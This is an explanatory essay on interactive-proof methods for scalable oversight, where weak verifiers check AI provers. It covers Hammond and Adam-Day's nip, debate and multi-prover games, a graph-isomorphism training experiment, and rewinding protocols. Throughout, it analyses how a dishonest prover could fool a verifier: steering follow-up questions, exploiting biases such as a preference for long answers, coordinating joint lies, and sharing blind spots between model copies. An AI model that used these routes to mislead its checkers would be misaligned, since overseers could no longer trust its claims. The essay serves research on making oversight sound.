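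Repetition can make even this system reliable. If the verifier runs the protocol 1,000 times and accepts the claim when at least 55% of the runs accept, the chance of a wrong final verdict is below 0.1%, whether the claim is true or false.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the sum of the errors approaches 1. If the sum falls short of 1 by g, a standard bound guarantees final errors of at most 1% after about 9.2/g² runs. That is about 920 runs when g is 0.1, but 9.2 million when g is 0.001, and each run is a whole conversation. For this reason, the formal definition limits how fast g can shrink as inputs get longer.

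Repetition also requires the two bounds to hold on every input. Suppose a verifier accepts 99% of false claims with a probability of 5% each, and the other 1% with a probability of 70% each. After 1,000 runs with the same threshold, it almost never accepts claims in the first group and almost always accepts those in the second. The average rate of accepting false claims falls from about 5.7% to 1%, but the worst-case rate rises from 70% to nearly 100%. Repetition does not help if the verifier is a language model that gives the same verdict every time.

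The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. With a soundness error of 0.50, a verifier that stopped as soon as its acceptance rate passed 55% could accept a false claim after the first run with probability one half. The same risk exists within a single nip conversation, because the verifier decides when to stop asking questions.

Zhang and colleagues give a stopping rule that avoids this. The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1. Before each check, it fixes a number q such that a false claim passes with probability at most q. If the claim passes, the verifier divides the evidence by q; if it fails, the verifier rejects. It accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error it tolerates. For a false claim, the expected evidence never rises, because each check multiplies the evidence by 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise ends in rejection. The probability that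 the evidence ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, however the prover behaves and however long the conversation lasts.

In the conference-schedule example, suppose there are 20 requirements and the organiser tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule. A random check then has a q of 0.95, so the organiser needs 59 passes, assuming no slips in checking. If the organiser also asks follow-up questions, the prover's replies influence what is asked next, so a dishonest prover could steer the questions towards the sound parts of the schedule. Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping some checks random. If each round is equally likely to be a random check or a follow-up, q is 0.975 even if the follow-ups catch nothing, and the organiser needs 119 passes.

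Nobody can supply q for a learned verifier. Zhang and colleagues would allow a language model to do the checking only if its chance of passing a false claim had a bound that held against every prover. They note that good average performance can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit, such as a preference for longer answers.

### When average training is enough

Theorem 8 needs low worst-case errors, but ordinary training lowers the average error on a sample. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which this is enough:

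- The sample is representative of the worst case. With enough data, the highest error in the sample is close to the highest error over all inputs, whatever strategies the agents use.
- Training for the average does not sacrifice hard examples. On the sample, the strategies with the lowest average error have a highest error within some amount ρ of the lowest achievable.

With high probability, the worst-case loss after average training is then within about ρ of the best possible. The proof adds the gaps in the two conditions and uses the fact that the worst error in a sample cannot exceed the worst error over all inputs.

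The result is useful only if ρ is small. In the four-input example from the previous section, a verifier that minimises its average error probability uses only rule 3, which is always wrong on T and F. Using each rule a third of the time would reduce the highest error probability from 1 to 1/3, so ρ is at least 2/3, even if the training data contain every input in the right proportions.

Hammond and Adam-Day also describe a class of problems that meets both conditions. To make the sample representative, they assume that the inputs form a bounded space, that data can come from every part of it, and that the error probabilities of two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, for some constant L. If a sample has a point near every possible input, it has one near the worst input, with almost the same error probability.

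The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line of length 1, L is 2, and the sample must reveal the worst error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their formula gives 117 examples. For a ten-dimensional cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, it gives about 340 trillion.

Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for language. In Hammond and Adam-Day's example of a buggy program, the bug is a 4 changed to a 5. A verifier that accepts everything is right about the original and wrong about the altered version, so its error probability jumps from 0 to 1 when one character changes. If distance is the number of changed characters, L is at least 1. To reveal the worst error to within 0.1, a sample must then have a point within a fraction of a character of every input, so it must contain every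 possible input. A different measure of distance might put the two programs far apart, but it would have to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, which is the verifier's task.

Hammond and Adam-Day meet the other condition by assuming that inputs with nearly the worst error are common enough to raise the average noticeably. Rare failures break this assumption, and they are the main reason to care about the worst case. If a verifier errs 90% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, their formula gives a ρ of at least 0.89, and the bound is almost useless.

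Proposition 9 also covers new inputs but not new provers. A verifier could meet both conditions with the prover it trained with and still be misled by a later prover that finds a more persuasive false argument. Hammond and Adam-Day offer the result only to "gesture at" the kind of problem where average-case optimisation might suffice, and they call worst-case optimisation inherently intractable in very complex settings.

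### An adversary that picks the inputs

The alternative is to search for hard inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day add a third agent, the adversary, which picks one true claim and one false claim after the verifier and prover have committed to their strategies. If e₁ and e₀ are the verifier's error probabilities on those two claims, the losses are:

- Verifier: e₁ + e₀
- Prover: e₁ − e₀
- Adversary: −(e₁ + e₀)

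The adversary does best by choosing the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier errs most. The other two losses then become W₁ + W₀ and W₁ − W₀, as in nip. By Proposition 10, the two games have the same approximate equilibria for the prover and verifier if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

This removes the need for a representative sample, but the proof requires the adversary to find exactly the worst inputs among all possible inputs. A real adversary searching through programs and descriptions would miss some, so the verifier's errors on the inputs it did find would only be a lower bound on the worst case. Such an adversary can still be useful in training, because the verifier can learn to avoid each failure the adversary finds.

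The adversary also needs reliable labels for which claims are true. With code, a failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still have a bug. An adversary searching for "correct" programs that the verifier rejects would tend to find these buggy programs, because a good verifier should reject them. Training on them would then penalise the verifier for rejecting incorrect programs.

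Hammond and Adam-Day trained on labelled samples in their experiments. In their 2025 conference slides, they say that the equilibria are challenging to reach and that training algorithms still need much improvement.

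## Training small networks on graph isomorphism

Theorem 8 describes what happens in nip when the verifier commits first and the prover replies as well as it can. Ordinary training does not follow that order, because both networks change together and each is updated as if the other were fixed. Hammond and Adam-Day describe several training methods that give the verifier the lead, but their first experiment, on pairs of small graphs, used a simpler method.

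### How to train a verifier that leads

Training changes a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that lower its loss. To make the verifier the leader, a designer can train the prover in a fast inner loop and the verifier in a slow outer loop. The prover can then adapt to each change in the verifier, so the verifier always faces something close to the best reply. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes two versions of this method. The prover can train until it stops improving before each verifier step, or both can train at once while the verifier's steps keep shrinking relative to the prover's.

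Speed alone is not always enough. Suppose each network has one parameter: v is how much evidence the verifier demands, and p is how much the prover supplies. The losses are:

- Prover: ½(p − v)²
- Verifier: ½v² − p

The prover does best by supplying exactly as much evidence, p, as the verifier demands, v. The verifier's loss falls as p rises and grows as v rises. If the verifier treats p as fixed, it lowers v to 0, and the prover then supplies nothing. A faster prover does not change this. But if the verifier accounts for p following v, its loss becomes ½v² − v, which is lowest when v is 1.

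In general, the slope of the verifier's loss L_v is

∂L_v/∂v + (∂L_v/∂p) × (dp/dv).

Ordinary training uses only the part before the plus sign. The rest is a correction for the prover's reply. At the best reply, the slope of the prover's loss L_p is zero, and it has to stay zero as v changes, which gives

dp/dv = −(∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ × ∂²L_p/∂p∂v.

In the example, dp/dv is 1 and the correction is −1, so the slope is v − 1 and training settles at v = 1. Hammond and Adam-Day's printed update is missing a pair of brackets, which reverses the sign of the correction and would push v in the wrong direction.

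Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, proved that a two-speed method with this correction is likely to end up near a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. In their experiments with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and the other learns to detect it, the correction stopped the two networks from cycling. The proof assumes smooth losses, but the worst-case losses in nip can have kinks where one input replaces another as the worst.

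The computation required is a bigger obstacle. When the prover has many parameters, ∂²L_p/∂p² is a matrix called the Hessian, with one row and one column per parameter. A prover with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the correction needs its inverse. Hammond and Adam-Day call this intractable for large provers.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a method that needs less computation, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It replaces the inverse Hessian with the prover's step size, so the verifier accounts for only one future step of the prover's training. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, v settles at 0.1 and the verifier gets about a fifth of the possible improvement. But looking even one step ahead can change the outcome of a game. When Foerster and colleagues had two ordinary learners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly,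 both usually learned to defect. Two LOLA learners cooperated because they learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

LOLA may fail to converge. When both agents use it, each wrongly assumes the other is an ordinary learner that will adapt to it, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) fixes this by blending LOLA with LookAhead, a method that predicts the opponent's next step without trying to influence it. The problem should be smaller in nip if only the verifier uses LOLA, since the prover would then be the ordinary learner that LOLA assumes.

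*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the correction and relies on the difference in speed. That fails in the example with v and p, but it might work in nip. A flexible prover can learn its best proofs of true claims and its best lies about false ones separately. Once it has both, a small change in its behaviour barely affects the verifier's loss, so ∂L_v/∂p is close to zero and the correction nearly vanishes. The correction matters more when the same parameters control the proofs and the lies, so that improving one makes the other worse.

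None of these methods helps if the verifier ignores messages completely. The prover's loss is then the same whatever it sends, so the Hessian is zero and has no inverse, and LOLA's correction is also zero. The agents have to try messages at random until some turn out to be useful.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained every agent in the graph experiment with independent PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected, while limiting how much one update can change the agent's behaviour. "Independent" means that each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. The training did not correct for the prover's reply, and the paper gives a single learning rate of 0.003, with no slower one for the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day also did not use the worst-case methods from the previous section. Theorem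 8's guarantee therefore does not cover the trained networks, as they acknowledge.

### Graphs that a weak verifier cannot tell apart

The claim in this experiment is that two graphs *are* isomorphic, the opposite of the claim in the coin-tossing conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices, joining any two vertices with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Half the graph pairs were isomorphic. They used 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing, and trained each protocol for 5,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds.

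They controlled the difficulty with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a simple procedure for showing that two graphs differ:

1. Give every vertex the same colour.
2. In each round, give every vertex a new colour that depends on its old colour and the old colours of its neighbours.
3. If one graph has more vertices of some colour than the other, the graphs are not isomorphic.

After one round, the colours show how many neighbours each vertex has. After two, they also show how many neighbours those neighbours have. The colours never distinguish some non-isomorphic graphs, such as the hexagon and the two triangles from the first section, where every vertex has two neighbours of its own colour in every round.

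The agents read the graphs with graph neural networks. Each layer updates the numbers attached to a vertex using those of its neighbours, so it provides at most as much information as one round of the test. The prover had five layers and the verifier two. Another layer then compared the vertices of the two graphs, but this added no information about the structure of either graph. A verifier on its own therefore cannot separate two graphs that need three rounds.

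Of the 5,000 non-isomorphic pairs, 10% needed one round, 20% needed two and 70% needed more. A two-layer verifier can therefore recognise at most 1,500 of them by comparing the graphs. If it accepts everything else, it is right on 6,500 of the 10,000 pairs, or 65%.

A verifier could exceed 65% accuracy without any help from the prover by exploiting the way Hammond and Adam-Day built the data. They made half of the isomorphic pairs by copying graphs from the non-isomorphic pairs and shuffling the labels, and made the other half from new random graphs. The graphs in the hard non-isomorphic pairs are probably unusual, because most random graphs of this size are easier to tell apart. If a verifier learned to recognise these graphs and rejected every pair that contained them, it would be right about the 3,500 hard non-isomorphic pairs and wrong about roughly 1,750 isomorphic copies. Its accuracy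 could then reach about 82.5%. An accuracy above 65% is therefore not by itself evidence that the verifier has learned to use the prover.

### Asking for a matching vertex

Messages in this experiment name vertices, which allows a simple strategy that Hammond and Adam-Day describe. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph, and the prover has to point to a similar one in the other. If the prover can, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

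Take two graphs with five vertices each. Graph 1 is a path, A–B–C–D–E. Graph 2 is a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, plus a separate edge between 4 and 5. Both graphs have three vertices with two neighbours and two vertices with one neighbour, so a one-layer verifier cannot tell them apart. Suppose that naming a vertex marks it in the verifier's network, so that the verifier can see which vertices are joined to it. The prover wants the verifier to accept, and its best replies are as follows:

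- If the verifier names A, the prover has to choose 4 or 5, the only vertices with one neighbour. But A's neighbour has another neighbour, while 4 and 5 have only each other. The verifier rejects.
- If the verifier names B, the prover has to choose a vertex in the triangle. But B is joined to a vertex with only one neighbour, and no vertex in the triangle is. The verifier rejects.
- If the verifier names C, the prover can choose 1. Both vertices have two neighbours, each with one other neighbour, so the one-layer verifier sees no difference and accepts.

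D works like B, and E works like A. A randomly chosen vertex therefore exposes the false claim with probability 4/5. If the verifier asks three times, choosing a vertex independently at random each time, the prover avoids detection with probability (1/5)³, or 0.8%. When the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always give the true counterpart and pass.

The strategy depends on the marks. Without them, two graphs that the verifier cannot distinguish have the same number of vertices of each colour, so the prover can always find a vertex of the right colour. A two-layer verifier can use the marks to distinguish even the hexagon from the two triangles, because the marked vertex's two neighbours are joined to each other in a triangle but not in the hexagon.

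For some pairs of graphs, the verifier needs to ask more than one question. The Shrikhande graph and the 4 × 4 rook graph each have 16 vertices with six neighbours, and the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot distinguish them even after one vertex in each is marked. The verifier can distinguish them by also asking about a neighbour of the first vertex. The two marked vertices then have two neighbours in common, which are joined to each other in the rook graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) builds test graphs from this pair for language models that act as provers. It uses a fixed protocol to check that graphs are *not* isomorphic, so its verifier does not have to learn what to ask.

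In adp, the verifier cannot choose the vertex, so a prover defending the false claim about the path and the triangle would send the pair C and 1. The verifier could reject messages about C, but it would need a rule for which vertices to accept in every graph it might receive, and the prover would choose the most misleading vertex that the rule allowed.

This weakness comes partly from the message format. The full proof that two graphs are isomorphic is the renaming described in the first section. For five vertices, that is a list of five matched pairs, which would fit in a single, longer message. Hammond and Adam-Day's agents could name only a pair of vertices at a time, so the adp prover could not send the full proof. With longer messages, adp could in principle solve this task perfectly.

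### What the trained verifiers could do

Under nip, the verifiers learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly when they interacted with the trained prover. Performance did not improve under adp, debate or mnip, the protocol in which the verifier questions two provers that cannot confer. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because the matching strategy is impossible in adp and, they believe, harder to learn with two provers. In debate, for instance, one prover gains when the verifier rejects, so it has an incentive to point to a bad match even when a good one exists.

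If "valid instances" means isomorphic pairs, near-perfect performance on them shows low completeness error but is little evidence of soundness, because a verifier that accepted everything would also score perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report a separate rate for false claims, and they did not freeze the verifier and retrain the prover against it, as Anil and colleagues did. The verifier may have learned the matching strategy, or it may be relying on a habit in the prover's replies that a new prover would not share. Transcripts would have helped to distinguish the two, but the paper includes them only for the code task.

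The comparison across model sizes is better evidence that the conversation helped. Hammond and Adam-Day varied the width and depth of the nip verifier and compared each version with one that used the same protocol but received random replies. This is a stricter baseline than a solo verifier because random replies can be useful. For the hexagon and the triangles, for example, any vertex will do as a reply, so a random prover helps as much as a capable one. Large verifiers solved the task and small ones did not. A trained prover most helped the verifiers that could not solve the task alone but could after learning to question the prover, which are the ones an interactive proof is meant to help.

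Making the verifier deeper did not improve adp, debate or mnip. This is surprising, because each extra layer should let the verifier separate more pairs by itself, and it can always ignore the provers. The lack of improvement suggests that these protocols also made training harder, whether or not they allowed the matching strategy. Independent PPO gives the verifier no credit for changing how the provers behave later, so the agents may have settled on messages that helped none of them. Hammond and Adam-Day did not test whether LOLA or a slower verifier would have changed this.

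In a separate test of nip, accuracy jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, the size used in the main comparison, so nip might have looked no better than the other protocols with less data. Debate or mnip might have made a similar jump with more data, since both allow the verifier to query one prover for a matching vertex and ignore the other.

The experiment supports the claim that a verifier can learn to get useful help from a prover when its training labels indicate only whether each pair is isomorphic. It does not rank the protocols, because the task has a short solution that suits nip, the message format rules out the natural proof in adp, and the comparison used one training method at one dataset size. Hammond and Adam-Day call the experiment a warm-up, and they used the same graphs to study how much the prover reveals in zk-nip. A language model checking code has no single question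 to ask that is equivalent to "which vertex matches this one?", so success on the graphs gives little indication of how well nip will do there.

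## Several isolated provers and the cross-checking of answers

In nip, one prover receives every question, so it can make each new answer consistent with its earlier ones. A multi-prover proof removes this advantage by dividing the questions between provers that cannot communicate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed the idea in 1988. They were inspired by a detective who questions suspects in separate rooms, according to Crépeau and Yang's *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018).

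Before the questioning starts, the provers may agree on any strategy and share a list of random numbers. After that, they cannot communicate, and each sees only its own exchange with the verifier. Completeness error means the same as with one prover. Soundness error becomes the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, taken over all false claims and all pairs of provers.

### The basic check

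The simplest cross-check has three steps:

1. The verifier asks the first prover three questions.
2. It picks one of the three at random and asks the second prover the same question.
3. It rejects if the two answers differ, or if the first prover's three answers do not fit the claim.

The second prover does not know what else the first was asked, so it effectively has one fixed answer to each possible question. If the first prover gives a different answer to any of its three questions, the verifier has at least a one-in-three chance of repeating that question to the second prover and catching the contradiction. If the provers contradict each other in every run, the probability that they go uncaught through 20 runs, each with fresh questions, is at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003.

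However, provers can often avoid contradicting each other. Suppose four vertices, A to D, are all joined to each other. The provers claim that three colours are enough to colour the vertices so that joined vertices always differ. This is false, because all four vertices need different colours. The verifier asks for the colours of three randomly chosen vertices and requires three different answers. A single prover always passes by answering red, green and blue, whichever vertices the verifier names.

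With a second prover, that trick no longer always works. The second prover's prepared answers use three colours for four vertices, so at least two vertices, say A and D, have the same colour. Two of the four possible sets of three vertices contain both A and D. If the verifier asks about one of those sets, the first prover has to change the colour of A or D, and the verifier notices with probability 1/3. For the other two sets, the provers can answer consistently. The verifier therefore catches them with probability 1/6 in each run, and they have about a 2.6% chance of passing 20 runs.

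A verifier can check a long computation by putting well-designed questions to two provers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Babai, Fortnow and Lund in which the verifier's work for a computation of T steps grows only with a power of log T, apart from the time needed to read the input. The verifier can therefore check an exponentially long computation in modest time. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser noticed that each prover could write out its answers to every possible question in advance. These answers form a document far too long to read in full, which the verifier checks by reading a few random places.

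### The mnip protocol and Theorem 11

Hammond and Adam-Day's mnip protocol is nip with two provers, each on its own channel. In the runs they print from the code task, the verifier sends each prover one question per round, reads both replies, and then either asks two more questions or decides. W₁ and W₀ are again the verifier's highest error probabilities on true and false claims, and the losses are:

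- Verifier: W₁ + W₀
- Each prover: W₁ − W₀

The provers share a loss, so neither gains by exposing the other's lie.

Theorem 11 is the counterpart of Theorem 8. For any problem with a valid proof system, two provers and a verifier form a valid multi-prover system exactly when they are an approximate verifier-leading *correlated* Stackelberg equilibrium of the mnip game. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their actions on a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no player gains by being the only one to ignore it. Hammond and Adam-Day need a correlated equilibrium because the provers can agree on a joint strategy and share random numbers.

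Choosing a joint strategy matters more than sharing random numbers. For any given claim, the provers could find the random numbers that serve them best and use those every time, so sharing them never improves the provers' best chance of success. Changing their strategies together can improve it. Suppose the verifier asks both provers whether a false claim is true and accepts only if both say yes. If both currently say no, neither gains by switching alone, because the verifier still rejects, but if both switch, the verifier always accepts.

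The usual definition of a correlated equilibrium covers only changes by one player at a time, so the two honest provers would qualify as stable despite the joint lie available to them. Hammond and Adam-Day's proof instead treats the pair as a single player that chooses both strategies. Soundness requires this condition, which is stronger than the name "correlated equilibrium" suggests. The rest of the proof follows that of Theorem 8 and has the same gap. Setting the provers' tolerance to zero repairs it here too.

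The difference also matters in training because independent PPO, which Hammond and Adam-Day used on the graphs, updates each prover as if the other were fixed. It can therefore miss lies that work only when both provers tell them. A verifier trained this way might look sound only because its provers never learned to coordinate, and a later pair that did could fool it.

A trained verifier may not learn to cross-check either. Hammond and Adam-Day print two mnip runs, and in neither does the verifier ask both provers the same question. In the run from before training, the program had to count the students who failed an exam, and the verifier asked each prover about different branches of the code. In the run from after training, the program had to compare a fraction with a continued fraction. The verifier asked the first prover how the loop built the fraction and the second whether the order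 of operations could cause errors. It then asked one about very large numbers and the other about the final comparison. These questions overlap in subject, but the verifier mostly split a list of checks between the provers. Two runs are a small sample, but they suggest that mnip's gains on code may have come from asking more questions rather than from comparing answers.

### What isolation means for two copies of one model

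Separate channels do not guarantee isolation, because the verifier can carry messages between the provers. Crépeau and Yang illustrate this with a deliberately absurd protocol. The verifier sends a secret random string to the first prover, forwards that prover's reply to the second, and accepts if the second can name the secret. The provers can always pass, even though they cannot communicate directly, because the first can reply with the secret and the verifier will deliver it to the second.

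A language model acting as verifier could easily make the mistake of telling one prover what the other has said. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that a verifier might check one prover's answers by sending them to another. In one of their printed debates, the verifier asks the first prover a question that begins "Given the explanation about sorting from Expert_2". This does no harm when the provers are opponents, but in mnip, where they are allies, it would reveal one prover's answer to the other.

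Crépeau and Yang recommend that each question depend only on messages from the prover that will receive it. One way to do this is to give each prover its own verifier. The verifiers choose their questions together beforehand and compare the answers only at the end. The basic check fits this pattern because the verifier can choose the three questions and the repeated one in advance. But the rule would prevent a verifier from asking one prover about something suspicious the other said.

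If the provers are two copies of one language model, they have the same weights, so even in perfect isolation they have in effect agreed on their answers beforehand. Classical soundness covers this case because it holds even against provers that planned everything together. In the colouring example, however much the provers coordinate beforehand, no fixed set of colours will satisfy every question.

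Nobody knows how to write questions with this property for a program and its English description. Suppose a loop skips the last item in a list and both copies overlook the bug. When asked separately, each says the loop covers the whole list. Their answers agree, so the cross-check, which detects only contradictions, misses the bug. Provers built from two different models would share fewer mistakes, but they would disagree more often about correct programs, which would raise the completeness error. Two copies can also describe the same fact in different words, so the verifier has to judge whether their answers conflict.

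Debate has the same weakness, since an opponent cannot point to a bug it has not noticed. But if a copy does notice the bug, a debater arguing for rejection gains by revealing it, while an mnip prover gains by hiding it. On the other hand, debate depends on the debaters being opposed, and gives the judge little protection if both support the same lie. Soundness in mnip does not require either prover to be honest, but it does require the provers to be isolated from each other.

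### The ranking by complexity class

Hammond and Adam-Day rank the protocols by the hardest problems they can handle in theory. A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar computing resources, and each class in the table includes the ones above it.

| Protocol | Class | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| adp | NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short written proof that a computer can check quickly |
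| mac | MA | The same, except that the checker may toss coins and make occasional errors |
| nip and debate | PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| mnip | NEXP | Problems where the written proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check |

Crépeau and Yang tentatively ask whether a verifier that relays messages could take mnip beyond NEXP. It cannot if the provers are non-quantum, because two tables listing each prover's replies to every possible sequence of messages form an exponentially long proof, and a computer can work out from them how often the verifier would accept.

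The protocols' theoretical ranking predicts little about their experimental results. Graph isomorphism is in NP, so all the protocols are powerful enough for it in theory, yet only nip improved in training. On the code task, nip and mnip performed similarly despite the large gap in their theoretical power.

One reason is that the classes assume inputs that grow without limit and provers that can compute anything. A language model cannot carry out the exponentially long computations that separate mnip from nip. If the provers are limited to polynomial work, a verifier with a large enough polynomial time limit could do the same work itself, and the ranking no longer separates the protocols. It is then more useful to compare how much work each protocol saves the verifier.

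The ranking also assumes that the agents reach the right equilibrium. A designer choosing the verifier's questions by hand could use the classical protocols behind these classes, but a learned verifier has to find good questions during training. A more powerful protocol can make that harder by adding another agent that learns at the same time.

### Questions that only a person can answer

The ranking has a further problem when the task depends on human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that writes long legal contracts. Only a person can say whether a passage is acceptable, and asking about every passage would cost too much. They treat the person as a black box that anyone can question but nobody can see inside. A large database such as the web can also serve as the black box.

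A result about proofs *relativises* if it still holds when all the parties can query the same black box, whatever the box computes. The theorem that places debate in PSPACE relativises, but the corresponding theorems that place nip (one prover) in PSPACE and mnip (two isolated provers) in NEXP do not relativise.

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. One passage is bad, and the verifier can ask the person about only ten.

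- In nip, the prover says that every passage is fine. The verifier checks ten at random and finds the bad one with probability 1%.
- In mnip, both provers say that every passage is fine. They never contradict each other, so the chance is still 1%.
- In debate, the opponent names the bad passage, and the verifier needs to ask the person only once.

As described earlier, the classical protocols for one prover and for isolated provers avoid this problem for fully specified computations by rewriting the claim in terms of polynomials. This doesn't work for a person's judgement, because there is no formula to rewrite. The classical theorems still hold if the parties can also query a suitable polynomial version of the black box, but nobody can supply one for a person.

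This does not contradict Theorems 8 and 11, because both assume that a valid proof system exists. For a task like the contract, there may be no valid system that needs only a few human judgements, and in that case training cannot find a corresponding equilibrium. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a proof result irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativises. This requirement is too strong for tasks that people can specify fully, but fair for code with an informal description, where the final standard is what a person meant.

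### Debate with limited provers

Irving and colleagues' original theorem for debate relativises, but it assumes provers with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption with doubly efficient debate, in which the provers do a polynomial amount of work and the verifier does much less. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, under suitable assumptions a verifier can check any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements, and the rest of its work grows only in proportion to the length of one question to the human judge. Checking a contract with a million passages would therefore take the same number of human judgements as checking one with a thousand.

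The verifier avoids this work because the opponent finds the error. Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two equally able models with suitable incentives, and that one of them must tell the truth. The last requirement rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true of every task. If neither debater names the bad passage, the verifier must go back to checking passages at random.

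### One prover and answers that tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues remove the need for an opponent by restricting the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. Their main idea has three steps:

1. The prover says which questions the computation puts to the black box and what the answers are.
2. It proves that the computation, given those answers, produces the claimed output. With the answers filled in, no black box remains, so ordinary proof methods apply.
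3. The verifier picks a few of the questions at random and puts them to the black box itself.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers must also be wrong. If ε is 10%, each random check has at least a 10% chance of finding an error, and the chance that 44 checks all miss is below 1%. The number of checks needed is the same whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion.

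The prover can also lie about the questions, by reporting a correct answer to an easy question that was never part of the computation. If the questions depend only on the original input, the prover can give an ordinary proof that it worked them out correctly. If later questions depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues sort them into levels and check backwards from the last. Before the checks begin, the prover sends a short checksum for each level, which stops it from changing its record to suit what the verifier asks.

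One version of the protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time grows with the size of the computation. A second version uses cryptography to avoid most of this work, so it is sound only against provers that cannot break it. Chen and colleagues also give a cryptographic protocol for black boxes that are low-degree polynomials. It does not need robustness, and the verifier queries the black box only once.

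The contract is not robust, because changing the judgement of one passage changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human errors, but much less against a prover that chooses where to lie. If five people judge each of the 1,000 passages, the prover needs to change only three of the 5,000 answers (0.06%), all about the bad passage. The verifier would need well over a thousand checks to have a good chance of finding a changed answer. Protocols that rely on robustness are therefore better suited to questions such as whether most passages are clear than to questions that a single fault decides.

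### Restoring the prover instead of adding another

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the verifier's work for the same robust computations by letting it rewind the prover. If the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first. They call such a protocol a *rewindable* interactive proof.

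In the colouring example, the verifier saves the prover's state and asks for the colour of A. It then restores the state to ask about B, and restores it again to ask about D. The prover cannot adjust its answer about D to what it said about A, so it has one fixed colour for each vertex, just as the second prover did earlier. If A and D have the same colour, the verifier sees this directly. It now catches the lie in half of the runs rather than a sixth, and the chance of surviving 20 runs falls from 2.6% to about one in a million. The saved state must include the prover's random numbers, so that the same question asked from the same state always gets the same answer.

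In general, suppose a verifier asks a rewindable prover q questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most ε. Guan and colleagues show that two isolated provers can replace the rewindable one if the verifier asks the second prover one of the q questions, chosen at random. The soundness error is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)/q.

In the colouring example, q is 3 and ε is 1/2, which gives the 5/6 survival rate found earlier for two provers. With 100 questions and the same ε, the rate would be 99.5%, so the verifier would need many more runs. Replacing isolated provers with a rewindable one does not increase the error.

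Their protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and prepares a record of every step, including the black box's answers. It encodes the record so that false records differ from valid ones in many places, and keeps it in memory.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the record to check that the steps fit together and lead to the claimed output. It restores the prover before each reading.
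3. The verifier picks some of the black-box questions at random, reads the recorded answers and asks the black box itself.

The restoring prevents the prover from altering the record after seeing which places the verifier reads. Other practical systems do this by making the prover commit to its record cryptographically. Guan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method avoids cryptography, because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions that are facing more scrutiny as AI advances. Their guarantee holds even if a cheating prover has unlimited computing power. For a general computation, the verifier must first read the full description, but it can reuse that work for later inputs.

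### The digit experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of judge that Irving and colleagues used for debate, a classifier that receives only six non-black pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge served as the black box, classifying whether a given set of pixels looked like a given digit. The computation queried it on many random sets of pixels from one image and output "yes" if the judge classified more than half of them as the digit.

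The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million. The verifier's median number of queries to the black box stayed near 76, always between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the full computation made about 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier. The error probability was at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

The number of queries stayed level because the computations remained about as robust to wrong answers from the judge. A typical computation gave the same output even if about 31% of those answers were wrong. Each random check of a false output therefore has at most a 0.69 probability of missing a wrong answer, and the probability of 77 misses in a row is less than one in two trillion, whatever the number of views.

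The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was slower than the direct calculation up to about seven million views, but at the largest size it took about an eighth as long. The prover took roughly 60 times as long as the direct calculation. These figures understate the possible benefit because the experiment looked up the judge's answers in a precomputed table. If every answer came from a person or a large model, avoiding millions of queries would matter far more than the verifier's other work.

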